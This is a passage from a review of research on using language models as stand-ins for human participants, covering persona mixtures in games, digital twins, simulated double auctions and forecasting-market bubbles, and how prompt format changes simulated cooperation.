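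Manning and Horton had the same problem with GPT-4o, whose request was 19 in 87% of cases. To correct this, they wrote personas about strategic thinking, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and fitted the mixture of personas to the students' answers. This reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between simulated and human answers, which is zero for a perfect match, from 2.7 to 0.3.

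A close fit to one game is weak evidence that personas will predict choices in other games. In a second set of personas, each always picked a particular number from 11 to 20. The right mixture of these matched the students' choices perfectly, but it failed on two variants of the game because people changed their answers and the personas' answers were fixed. Personas based on historical figures didn't fit even the first game, although the procedure chose the best mixture it could find, with 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar. The strategic personas came much closer than plain GPT-4o on both variants.

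Manning and Horton then invented four games with different number ranges and recorded the simulated answers before recruiting 955 people to play. The strategic personas reduced the divergence between simulated and human answers by 53% to 73% compared with plain GPT-4o. In two of the games, the personas predicted the new players' answers better than the original students' answers did.

For the largest test, Manning and Horton varied the rules to define 883,320 games, some competitive and some cooperative, and drew 1,500 at random. They reused the personas they had fitted months earlier. After exclusions, 4,249 people each played one of 1,490 games. On average, the personas assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as plain GPT-4o did. The ratio was 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model, an established theory in which players think different numbers of steps ahead,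 and 1.38 against a game-theoretic equilibrium. Because the games were drawn at random, these averages apply to the whole set.

However, the ratio was only 1.22 against a forecast that gives every option the same probability. In a game with ten options, that is roughly like giving the human choice a 12% chance instead of 10%. The figures also imply that all three rivals did worse than this uniform forecast. The personas beat the best available theories of how people play an unfamiliar game, but those theories were easy to beat. Both authors declare the same interest in Expected Parrot.

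### Copies of real people

A digital twin is a language model whose persona contains detailed information about one real person. If twins answered as those people would, researchers could question a whole population of them without guessing the right mixture of types. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions so that others could build twins. They thought the first results were promising. Twins answered questions held back from them with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own earlier answers.

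Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results from a larger test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article, and put the same questions to each person's twin. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

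| What the simulation knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than that of random answers (0.629), and hundreds of personal answers make the twins barely more accurate than 14 demographic facts do. The personal answers do improve the correlation, which measures whether the twin of a person with a high score also scores high. For example, suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while the full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.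 Even so, the correlation of 0.197 is weak, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues had earlier reported much higher correlations for twins based on two-hour interviews. But they calculated the correlations across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. A correlation across questions can be high even if the twin is based on no information about the person. Almost everyone rates theft as worse than littering, for instance, so a generic twin that does the same will correlate with almost everyone. A seller who wants to know which customers will buy needs the correlation across people.

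Most of these results come from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also built twins with other models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none exceeded GPT-4.1's best correlation of 0.232.

### Too little variation

The twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.175 from those of a model with no personal information. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem.

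This matters in markets because demand depends on how much people differ. Suppose that customers value a meal at anything from $10 to $30, evenly spread, while their simulated counterparts value it at between $18 and $22. Both groups average $20. If the restaurant charges $23, 35% of the real customers will still buy the meal, but the simulation would predict no sales.

It is easy to make a model's answers more varied, but that doesn't necessarily make them more like people's. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's answers in the 11–20 game were more varied than people's and still didn't resemble them. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 classic studies with ten models and four ways of writing the personas. The simulated participants tended to split into opposing camps in cases where people clustered around a middle value. Changing how the personas were written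 had large effects but didn't consistently improve the match with people, and neither did using larger models or combining several models. Manning and Horton's mixtures produced a more human spread of answers, but setting the proportions required human answers to a related game.

### Memory or judgement?

Training data contain descriptions of famous experiments and their results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives the example of Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which about a third of participants went along with a group's obviously wrong answer. A model that conforms in the same situation may be susceptible to pressure, or may be repeating what it learned about Asch's study.

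Two comparisons suggest that some of the models' apparent success comes from memorization. Earlier studies had found that language models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest game, where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. In the 11–20 game, models behaved much less like people. When Gao and colleagues asked models to recite the instructions of each game, the models succeeded in 75% to 100% of attempts for the beauty contest and almost never for the 11–20 game. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern for the default effect, people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed it strongly in a well-known experiment but not at all in a new one.

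In both cases the familiar and unfamiliar tasks also differed in other ways, so memory may not be the whole explanation. Exposure to a task also doesn't guarantee that a model will match human choices, since the models did poorly on Charness and Rabin's games. Horton and colleagues add that memory isn't necessarily a fault. They think language models are often less like a weak student who memorises that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma than like a good one who memorises what an equilibrium is and can find it in a new game.

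*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 models on an altered ultimatum game. In the ordinary game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who wants points should refuse 37 and accept 45. The models responded to fixed offers from 10 to 50. Only the one model with reasoning training put its acceptance threshold where the new payoff required. Two moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a consistent threshold. Another put its threshold where people do in the ordinary game, as if it had memorised the result.

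All 12 models were open and fit on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models with reasoning training may well do better, though that wouldn't necessarily make them better stand-ins for people. Peng and colleagues found that twins already showed too much knowledge and chose the textbook answer too often. In Horton and colleagues' version of the box experiment, the more capable models clearly erred as people do only when instructed to be bad at maths.

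### The case for using them anyway

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept many of these criticisms but consider the problems solvable. The problems they list are too little diversity, bias against particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by non-human processes, and failure in new contexts. They suggest remedies including using long interviews instead of demographic labels, and asking the model to predict as an expert would instead of playing a persona. They also point out that most studies have tried only a few of the available methods.

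The strongest evidence that Anthis and colleagues cite is a study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues of 70 preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans. Anthis and colleagues report that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects, after adjustment for measurement error. A treatment effect is the difference that a change makes, such as how much more people support a policy after reading an argument for it.

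This is compatible with the failure of the twins, because GPT-4 can predict how an argument will shift average opinion without being able to predict which people it will persuade. Even the twins were more useful for averages than for individuals. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying roughly ten people. That is useful when no human answers are available, but adding more twins would not reduce the error as surveying more people would.

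It is hard to know in advance which of a model's averages to trust. *CogGym* (2026) compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with people on cognitive science experiments, some of which the researchers repeated with new participants. In nine of the repeated experiments, the new participants' averages explained between 75% and 99% of the variation in the original human averages, while Gemini's answers explained between 35% and 95%. Gemini did slightly better than the new participants in two of the nine and explained less than half of the variation in three.

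Models also tend to exaggerate effects, so some researchers propose using them to rank interventions without relying on the predicted effect sizes. A shopping platform could simulate twenty ways of asking customers to approve an agent's purchase, then test only the most promising few on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such rankings are coarser than they look. How much coarser depends on the domain, and researchers can find out only by publishing the simulated rankings alongside the human results.

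## Do markets of language models behave like markets of people?

Language models that misjudge individual choices might still predict a market, because some markets correct their traders' mistakes. A seller who asks too much finds no buyer and has to lower the price. Other markets magnify mistakes: if investors buy a share because they expect its price to rise, their buying raises the price and seems to confirm their expectation. Researchers have tested language models in both kinds of market and compared the results with how people traded under nearly the same rules.

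### A market that ran out of turns

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (September 2026) repeats the first of Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments with 22 copies of a language model in place of his 22 traders. The 11 buyers have values from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and the 11 sellers have costs in the same range. Each trader can trade one unit in each of five rounds. At a price of $2.00, six buyers and six sellers can trade without a loss, so economic theory predicts six trades at about that price. The largest possible total gain from trade is $7.50 per round. The sixth trade adds nothing to this total because the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both $2.00.

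The traders deal through an order book, which shows the highest standing bid and the lowest standing asking price. On each turn, the code picks a trader at random, and that trader may name a price. Suppose the best bid is $1.60, the best asking price is $2.40, and the turn goes to a buyer who values the good at $2.75. If it bids $2.40 or more, it buys at once for $2.40 and earns 35 cents. If it bids between $1.60 and $2.40, its bid becomes the new best bid, which a seller may later accept. A bid of $1.60 or less has no effect. The round ends after 300 turns.

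The researchers ran this market ten times with each of three models from early 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured price dispersion as the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00, so a dispersion of 10 means that prices typically differed from $2.00 by 20 cents.

| Traders | Trades per round | Allocative efficiency | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 |
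|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2–3.8 | 0.36–0.67 | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3–5.4 | 0.58–0.83 | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5–6.2 | 0.79–0.91 | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5–7 | — | 11.8 | 3.5 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices converged toward $2.00, as people's did, but in the last round they were typically 23 cents off, compared with 7 cents for people. The human figures come from a single group of traders and don't include efficiency, so the comparison covers only prices and the number of trades.

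GPT-5.4's main failing was trading too little. In its worst round, the market achieved 36% of the possible gains, or about $2.70 of the $7.50. A seller with a cost of $1.00 could have accepted a bid of $2.50 and earned $1.50 immediately, but GPT-5.4 sellers typically undercut the best asking price by a cent and waited for the gap between bids and asking prices to close. Closing an 80-cent gap this way takes 80 turns, so a round has time for only three such trades. Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved about 99% of the gains in another double auction, so the problem was probably waiting rather than a lack of intelligence.

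The prompt may be part of the cause. In it, the researchers tell the traders to maximise their profit and mention that a cap on orders can end the round, but they don't say what the cap is. A trader who doesn't know when the market will close can't weigh an extra cent against the risk of missing the trade. The researchers accept that a higher cap might have led to more trades, but they argue that a slow market is worse even if it eventually reaches the right price. That is a good argument about trading software, which will often face deadlines, but it is less convincing as a comparison with Smith's traders, who had no limit of 300 turns.

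An earlier replication, Jia and Yuan's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024), had no such limit. They put ChatGPT-4 into the same market and ended a round only when nobody had changed a price after three reminders. Over five rounds, the traders made 29 of the 30 trades that theory predicts, at average prices between $2.02 and $2.20. But Jia and Yuan concluded that language models can't reach equilibrium, because dispersion rose from 4.2 to 20.0 before falling to 2.7. That final figure is lower than the one for Smith's traders, and Jia and Yuan reported only one session, so the fluctuations may have been due to chance. Their study also used a different model and matching procedure, so the comparison doesn't prove that the 300-turn limit caused GPT-5.4's trouble.

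### Why did the smaller model do better?

GPT-5.4 mini wasted fewer turns. Nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements on the best bid exceeded 25 cents, and its buyers typically accepted an asking price once it was within about 25 cents of the best bid. Its sellers conceded almost as little as GPT-5.4's, but a trade needs only one side to give way. Quick concessions can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted even wider gaps, of about 50 cents, and still made fewer trades in later rounds than in the first.

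The researchers warn that they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of model size, so it doesn't show that small models are generally better at trading or more like people. In the double auction in *Artificial Institutions*, the larger model did better. GPT-5 achieved 89.1% of the possible gains, compared with 80.4% for GPT-5 mini. Each trader in that market has only one turn per round, so none can keep changing its offer by a cent at a time. A larger model's persistence may be harmful only where the rules allow these small, repeated changes.

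The same paper shows that a model's performance in one kind of market is a poor guide to its performance in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all of the possible gains when a central mechanism matched sealed bids, but only 35.2% in the double auction. Models can also concede too much under some rules. When sellers posted take-it-or-leave-it prices, buyers got 84% of the gains on average across the four models, and when buyers posted the prices, sellers got 86%.

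Human traders can also leave a market where they do badly, but simulated traders may not. In the markets for expert services in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, some customers kept approaching sellers even though they would have earned more on average by staying away. This is the opposite of GPT-5.4's mistake of turning down profitable trades. Telling agents in both markets to be more eager, or more cautious, would therefore make one market more like a human market and the other less like one.

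### When forecasts set the price

In a double auction, a trader who insists on a bad price usually fails to trade. The economist Cars Hommes and colleagues designed a market with much weaker correction, and in 2008 they published the results of running it with people. Six participants act as advisers to pension funds and do nothing but forecast the price of a share. The higher their forecasts, the more shares the funds buy. The share pays an average dividend of 3 per period, while money in the bank earns 5%, so its fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. The price in each period is:

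price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 103 / 1.05, or about 98. The advisers have then overvalued the share by 40, but their forecasts are wrong by only 2. They earn points for accuracy, and would receive more than 90% of the maximum if they all kept forecasting 100. The pricing rule pulls the price back towards 60, but so weakly that a rising trend can overcome it.

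Five of the six human markets produced bubbles, and in some of them prices came close to 1,000, the highest forecast the software would accept. Participants learned of this limit only if they tried to exceed it.

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a similar experiment in March and April 2024. The price rule was the same apart from a little random noise, but participants forecast one period ahead instead of two. They also simulated a market that works the other way round, like that for a crop. Farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the extra supply lowers the price:

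price = (123 − average forecast) / 1.05

Here, forecasts of 100 lead to a price of about 22, so everyone immediately sees that they were wrong.

Both models reproduced the main difference between the two markets. Like people, they predicted that trends would continue in the share market but not in the crop market. People brought the crop price close to 60 within ten periods, while GPT-4 took 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 about 25. In the share market, the price made long swings around 60 with GPT-3.5 and settled slightly above 60 with GPT-4. Human markets showed both patterns, but human forecasters differed more from one another. Some gave weight to their own previous forecast, while others, unlike any of the model forecasters, used only the latest price and the trend.

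The success also depended on how many of its own earlier answers GPT-4 could see, even though it always received the full history of prices. Its markets settled when it could see three earlier answers, but didn't settle at all when it could see only the most recent one.

A simulated market can produce a realistic price chart for unrealistic reasons, as one GPT-3.5 bubble shows. The price stopped rising when one trader lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that it expected the price "to rise further in the next period". The researchers attribute the lower forecast to randomness in how the model generates answers. A person might have stopped the same rise by deciding that the share had become too expensive. If so, a warning about overpricing could end a human bubble sooner but might not affect the simulated one.

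### A share that everyone knows is worth 14

Forecasters risk no money and never decide whether to buy or sell. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which participants trade shares. Participants each start with 100 units of cash and four shares. Every period, cash earns 5% and a share pays a dividend of either 0.40 or 1.00, with equal probability. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. This equals the average dividend of 0.70 divided by the 5% interest rate, so a share's fundamental value is 14 throughout. A trader might still pay 20 in the hope of selling to someone else for 25.

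Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six language models, the newest from November 2024. The average price typically missed the fundamental value by about 21 units with people, about 5 with GPT-3.5, and less than 1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, while Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the share well below 14 for part of the time, further below than people ever did. Henning and colleagues advised against using language models to replace human participants in such experiments, or even to pilot the experiments.

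This advice has held up better than the impression that language models are level-headed traders. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used almost the same market, shortened to 20 periods, with 14 models from 2024 and 2025. This time Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the fundamental value by more than 4 units and GPT-4o by more than 5, although the prompt stated that the share was always worth exactly 14. The two experiments differed in prompt wording and market length, and nobody has tested which difference mattered.

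The gaps between models were even larger. Llama 3.1 70B mispriced the share by nearly 11 units, while Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size from the same developer, was off by only 0.2. DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost perfectly.

Ouyang and Sui's simulated traders also showed several habits that economists have documented in human investors. The traders were more likely to sell shares that had gained in value, and they expected recent price rises to continue. When bids exceeded offers, the price tended to rise in the next period, as Smith and colleagues had found with people in 1988. Ouyang and Sui think these parallels support using such markets to study bubbles. But they also report that the traders' habits appeared both in models that produced severe bubbles and in models that produced almost none. Finding these habits in a simulation is therefore little help in predicting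 whether it will produce a bubble or how large the bubble will be.

The models traded closely in line with their own forecasts, unlike human investors, who act only weakly on theirs. Ouyang and Sui suggest that this is because people procrastinate and face trading costs, while a model writes its forecast just before its order and so still has it in context when it decides.

The traders' written plans also suggest why they overpaid. Ouyang and Sui had another language model score the plans for 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the plans more often mentioned following the trend, and more often showed a trader recognising that the share was overpriced but intending to resell it. Unlike the GPT-3.5 trader whose forecast contradicted its explanation, these traders usually did what they had written. Their plans are therefore useful evidence about the average trader, but a single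 decision that contradicts a plan can still reverse a market's direction.

### Fifteen models and six human markets

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison with people so far. The experiment repeats co-author Hommes's 2008 forecasting market, with six traders and 50 periods, using 15 models from 2024 and 2025. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row.

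Four models produced a bubble in every run: OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and OLMo 3 Think, a small reasoning model from the research institute Ai2. Qwen3-32B produced one in 40% of its runs. The other ten models never did. Of these, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60, while the other seven made consistent forecasting errors too small to cause a bubble.

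Saxena and colleagues found that bubbles came mainly from models of moderate ability. Weaker models tended not to extrapolate strongly enough to overcome the pull towards 60, and the strongest ones worked out the fundamental value. The models in between recognised that a price was accelerating and predicted that it would keep accelerating. An experiment with Qwen3-14B, whose step-by-step reasoning can be turned on or off, supports the idea that this takes some ability. The model produced bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off.

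Qwen3-14B also matched people most closely. Its price peaked at a similar level and averaged 4.3 times the fundamental value, compared with 3.4 times in the human markets. In theory, even traders who forecast perfectly could sustain a bubble, as long as the gap between the price and the fundamental value of 60 grew by 5% per period. The gap clearly grew faster than this in four of the five human bubbles and 19 of Qwen3-14B's 20, which suggests speculation in both.

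The timing was very different, however. Human bubbles took about 16 periods to peak, and the price then halved in about 3. Qwen3-14B's bubbles took 7 periods to peak, and the price then took 9 to halve. A regulator who relied on the model would expect prices to rise faster and fall more slowly than they did in the human markets.

Saxena and colleagues argue that Qwen3-14B still describes people better than the standard assumption of rational expectations, which is that forecasts contain no systematic errors. They show this convincingly for the 2008 experiment. But with 15 models to choose from, one was likely to come fairly close to the human results, and choosing it after seeing those results is a form of fitting. Manning and Horton tested their fitted personas on new games before recommending them. Qwen3-14B would need a similar test in a market whose human results weren't used to select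 it.

Some models' knowledge of the original experiment further complicates the choice. When Saxena and colleagues showed the models the instructions and asked for their source, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the 2008 paper. Three of those four never produced a bubble, so recognising the experiment didn't make them copy its result. But o3's bubbles are hard to interpret, because it recognised the experiment and sometimes referred to laboratory experiments when explaining its forecasts. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of knowing the paper.

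### Six models in one market

Each of these forecasting markets contained six copies of one model. Real markets would mix software from several developers, so Saxena and colleagues also put six different models in one market. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and OLMo 3 Think, had always produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, while the other four (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 3 and a small version of DeepSeek's R1) never had.

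The mixed market produced bubbles in 26 of 50 runs that differed only in their random seed. In six of those runs, the price was fairly calm for the first 25 periods and became turbulent later, so someone who had watched only the first half would have judged the market safe.

The price rule helps to explain how a few traders can matter so much. Suppose that k of the six traders forecast 1.3 times the last known price, and the others always forecast 60:

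new price = ((k × 1.3 × last price + (6 − k) × 60) / 6 + 3) / 1.05

| Trend followers (k) | Where the price ends up, starting from 60 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 1 | about 64 |
| 2 | about 70 |
| 3 | about 83 |
| 4 | about 125 |
| 5 | rises until forecasts reach the limit of 1,000 |

The fifth trend follower affects the price far more than the first four together. With four, each increase of 1 in the price adds 0.83 to the next price, so the increases get smaller and the price settles near 125. With five, each increase of 1 adds 1.03, so the increases get larger. After about 30 periods the five forecasts reach 1,000, and the one trader who still forecasts 60 holds the price at about 806.

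The example also shows that the two bubble-prone models probably couldn't have caused the bubbles alone. With two trend followers of this strength, the price would have stopped at about 70. Even if four traders had forecast 1,000, the price couldn't have gone much above 650 while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash kept forecasting 60. Saxena and colleagues observed prices well above 650, so at least one of those two models must have stopped forecasting the fundamental value.

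To see how this happens, Saxena and colleagues put one copy of each model into a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60, earned little as the price rose, and started to follow the trend. Switching was sensible because the task was to predict the price, which was no longer 60. Human participants in an earlier experiment had sometimes made the same switch.

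GPT-5 Mini adapted gradually, first averaging the fundamental value of 60 with the trend, then no longer using the fundamental value at all. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the other traders' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with GPT-5 Mini's 320, but it also made the market more volatile. With Gemini 3 Flash in the market, bubbles took 6.1 periods to peak and 5.9 to halve, compared with about 9 periods for each with GPT-5 Mini.

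In the simple example k is fixed, but in the mixed market it effectively changes during the run, because traders switch when their forecasts fail. If the market is close to the tipping point, a few slightly high forecasts early on could lead one more trader to switch and so start a bubble. This would explain why the same six models produced such different outcomes, although Saxena and colleagues didn't test it directly.

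Share markets that mixed different models gave equally uneven results. Henning and colleagues ran three such markets, each with all six of their models, and one produced a bubble. Ouyang and Sui found that pairing a bubble-prone model with a steady one often reduced mispricing, but that some pairs mispriced shares as badly as the worse model did alone.

### Using the results

The choice of model is the main problem for simulations that use language models as stand-ins for people. An analyst who wants to know whether investors will overprice a new kind of asset could run the forecasting market with Gemini 3 Flash and never see a bubble, or with o3 and always see one. The analyst could justify the choice only with results from people trading in a similar market, and with those results might not need the simulation. Newer models are not a safer choice, because the models that kept the price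 at 60 were among the most capable and the least like people.

Comparisons between market rules are more promising. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed from people in many details, but markets of models and markets of people both followed trends less when high forecasts led to low prices. Such a comparison can be useful even if the simulated prices are wrong under both rules, just as a simulated ranking of interventions can be.

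The same failures are useful warnings when a simulation is meant to predict how deployed agents will behave. A firm that plans to let GPT-5.4 trade on its behalf would learn that the model may haggle over cents until the market closes. The firm could then state the deadline in the prompt and run the simulation again. The human results remain a benchmark for what the market can achieve.

The evidence is much weaker for a whole market of such agents. These experiments used general-purpose models with a prompt, whereas Ouyang and Sui point out that commercial trading systems often use models that developers have trained further for the task. None of the simulated markets mixed language models with human traders, as real exchanges would. The bubble rate of about one half comes from one particular set of six models. A firm can copy its own agent exactly, but it rarely knows what its competitors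 are running, and in the price example replacing one trader turned a stable market into a bubble.

The simulations show that models which keep prices stable on their own can join in a bubble when others start one. An exchange or regulator that approved trading agents one at a time would miss this. It would also have to repeat its tests after each update, because a new version can behave differently from the old one, as Llama 3.3 did from Llama 3.1.

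## How much do results change with the prompt, the model and the set-up?

GPT-4o priced a share almost correctly in Henning and colleagues' market but badly in Ouyang and Sui's, which was shorter and had a differently worded prompt. People might also trade differently in a shorter market, but rewording the prompt changes only the description of the market, so a researcher would hope that it makes no difference.

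In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested changes to the situation, which they call "design-level", and changes to its description, which they call "representation-level". One of the largest effects came from a change to the description.

### One persona in three formats

The main test was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But over ten rounds, two players who keep cooperating earn 30 points each, compared with 10 if they keep defecting.

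Two copies of the same model played ten rounds against each other, and the researchers ran each condition 30 times. Both copies had the persona of a strategic player, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table:

| Paragraph | Bullets | Table |
|---|---|---|
| "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | Goal: same words as the bullet |
| "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | Observation focus: same words |
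| "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | Strategy: same words |
| "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | Style: same words |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullets than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a longer study that followed in October, gives nearly the same figures and adds the table:

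| Model | Change in cooperation, paragraph to bullets | Change in cooperation, paragraph to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph format and 23.0% with the bullet format. A study that used only one format could have described the model as reliably cooperative or mostly selfish, depending on which it used. A researcher who repeated the test only on DeepSeek would have seen little sign that the format mattered.

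The three versions don't match word for word. The bulleted version makes staying competitive a separate instruction, which might encourage defection. But the table version contains the same instruction, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time with that version, so the extra emphasis can't fully explain the difference in cooperation, and the experiment doesn't identify the other causes.

Ye and colleagues also changed how they described the game. GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 percentage points more often when the choice was between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person than when it was described in the standard terms. So it cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard terms, compared with 98.2% for the same persona and payoffs in the persona experiment. One possible reason is that they asked the model for "a reasonable action" in the persona experiment, but told it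 to maximise total points in this one.

Some researchers deliberately change how a game is described. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) keeps the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but calls the two moves green and brown, so that the model is less likely to recognise the game and answer from memory.

The format of the agents' memory mattered less. Each agent received the history of earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference between formats was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 13.8 for Gemini, but Gemini's results varied too much between runs to distinguish its difference from chance. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which choices matter without testing them.

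### How a small difference grows

In these games, each agent's move becomes part of the other agent's next prompt. Suppose two agents cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect for the rest of the game. Each agent has a 1% chance per round of defecting unprovoked with one persona format, and a 10% chance with another. In the first round, the cooperation rates are 99% and 90%, a gap of 9 points. By the tenth round, most pairs with the second format have stopped cooperating, and the rates are 83% and 14%, a gap of 69 points. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the gap would stay at 9 points, because the agents would have nothing to retaliate against.

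To look for this effect, Ye and colleagues also had the models play four simple programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that chose at random, and one that copied its opponent's last move. Switching from the paragraph to the bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs, compared with 75 points against a copy of itself. The change was also larger against a copy for Claude Haiku 4.5 (78 points, compared with 32 against the programs) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (36 compared with 7), but smaller for DeepSeek (1 compared with 10).

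The comparison is flawed because the prompt changed along with the opponent. The prompt describes the opponent as another model with the same kind of prompt in games between two models, and as following a fixed policy in the other games. Some of the growth may therefore come from this difference in wording rather than from the interaction.

Interaction can also hide a difference between prompts. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated almost equally often when given the table and when given the paragraph. But against the program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table. An agent earns between 3 and 5 points per round against that program, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph. A firm that tested its agent only against copies of itself could miss that it exploits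 more generous opponents.

Differences stop growing in some settings. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics in pairs. When a model debated itself, the conversation settled into a pattern typical of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, Claude Haiku pulled other models towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. In a long negotiation, the choice of partner may therefore matter more than the wording of the opening offer.

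*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares parallel "worlds" in which agents' choices influence those who choose later. With most of the 13 models, stronger influence made the final result harder to predict. But unpredictability generally levelled off or fell as choices accumulated, so early leads did not keep increasing the differences between worlds.

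### Two audits of the same network

In the second experiment in both papers, a hundred agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation post, reply and repost on a simulated social network for 15 rounds. When Ye and colleagues rewired the network so that like-minded agents were slightly more likely to be connected, the share of interactions within an agent's own camp rose from 46% to 54%. One would expect this design change to have the same effect in a real network, so the result does not count against the simulation.

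The results for the network's other settings are more worrying, because the two papers report different results for the same model, GPT-5.2. In May, showing each agent ten posts instead of five increased clustering by opinion, while making agents more active had no significant effect. In October it was the other way round. The papers' different statistical tests can't explain why the estimated effect of the longer feed fell from 0.030 to 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, so chance or some other difference between the experiments must be responsible. Even a robustness test with 30 runs per condition may need repeating.

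### 252 ways to run one survey

If results depend this much on the set-up, a researcher can get almost any answer by trying several and reporting one. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much this choice can change the results of simulated surveys. The human data came from 85 people who answered questions about whether the world is just and about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans.

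Cummins had nine models answer as these people would. Cummins also varied the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail in the prompt, and whether the model received the questions together or separately. This made 252 combinations, most or all of them defensible.

The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.26 among real people, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among simulated people, with no obvious pattern to help a researcher choose a set-up. In one set-up with GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

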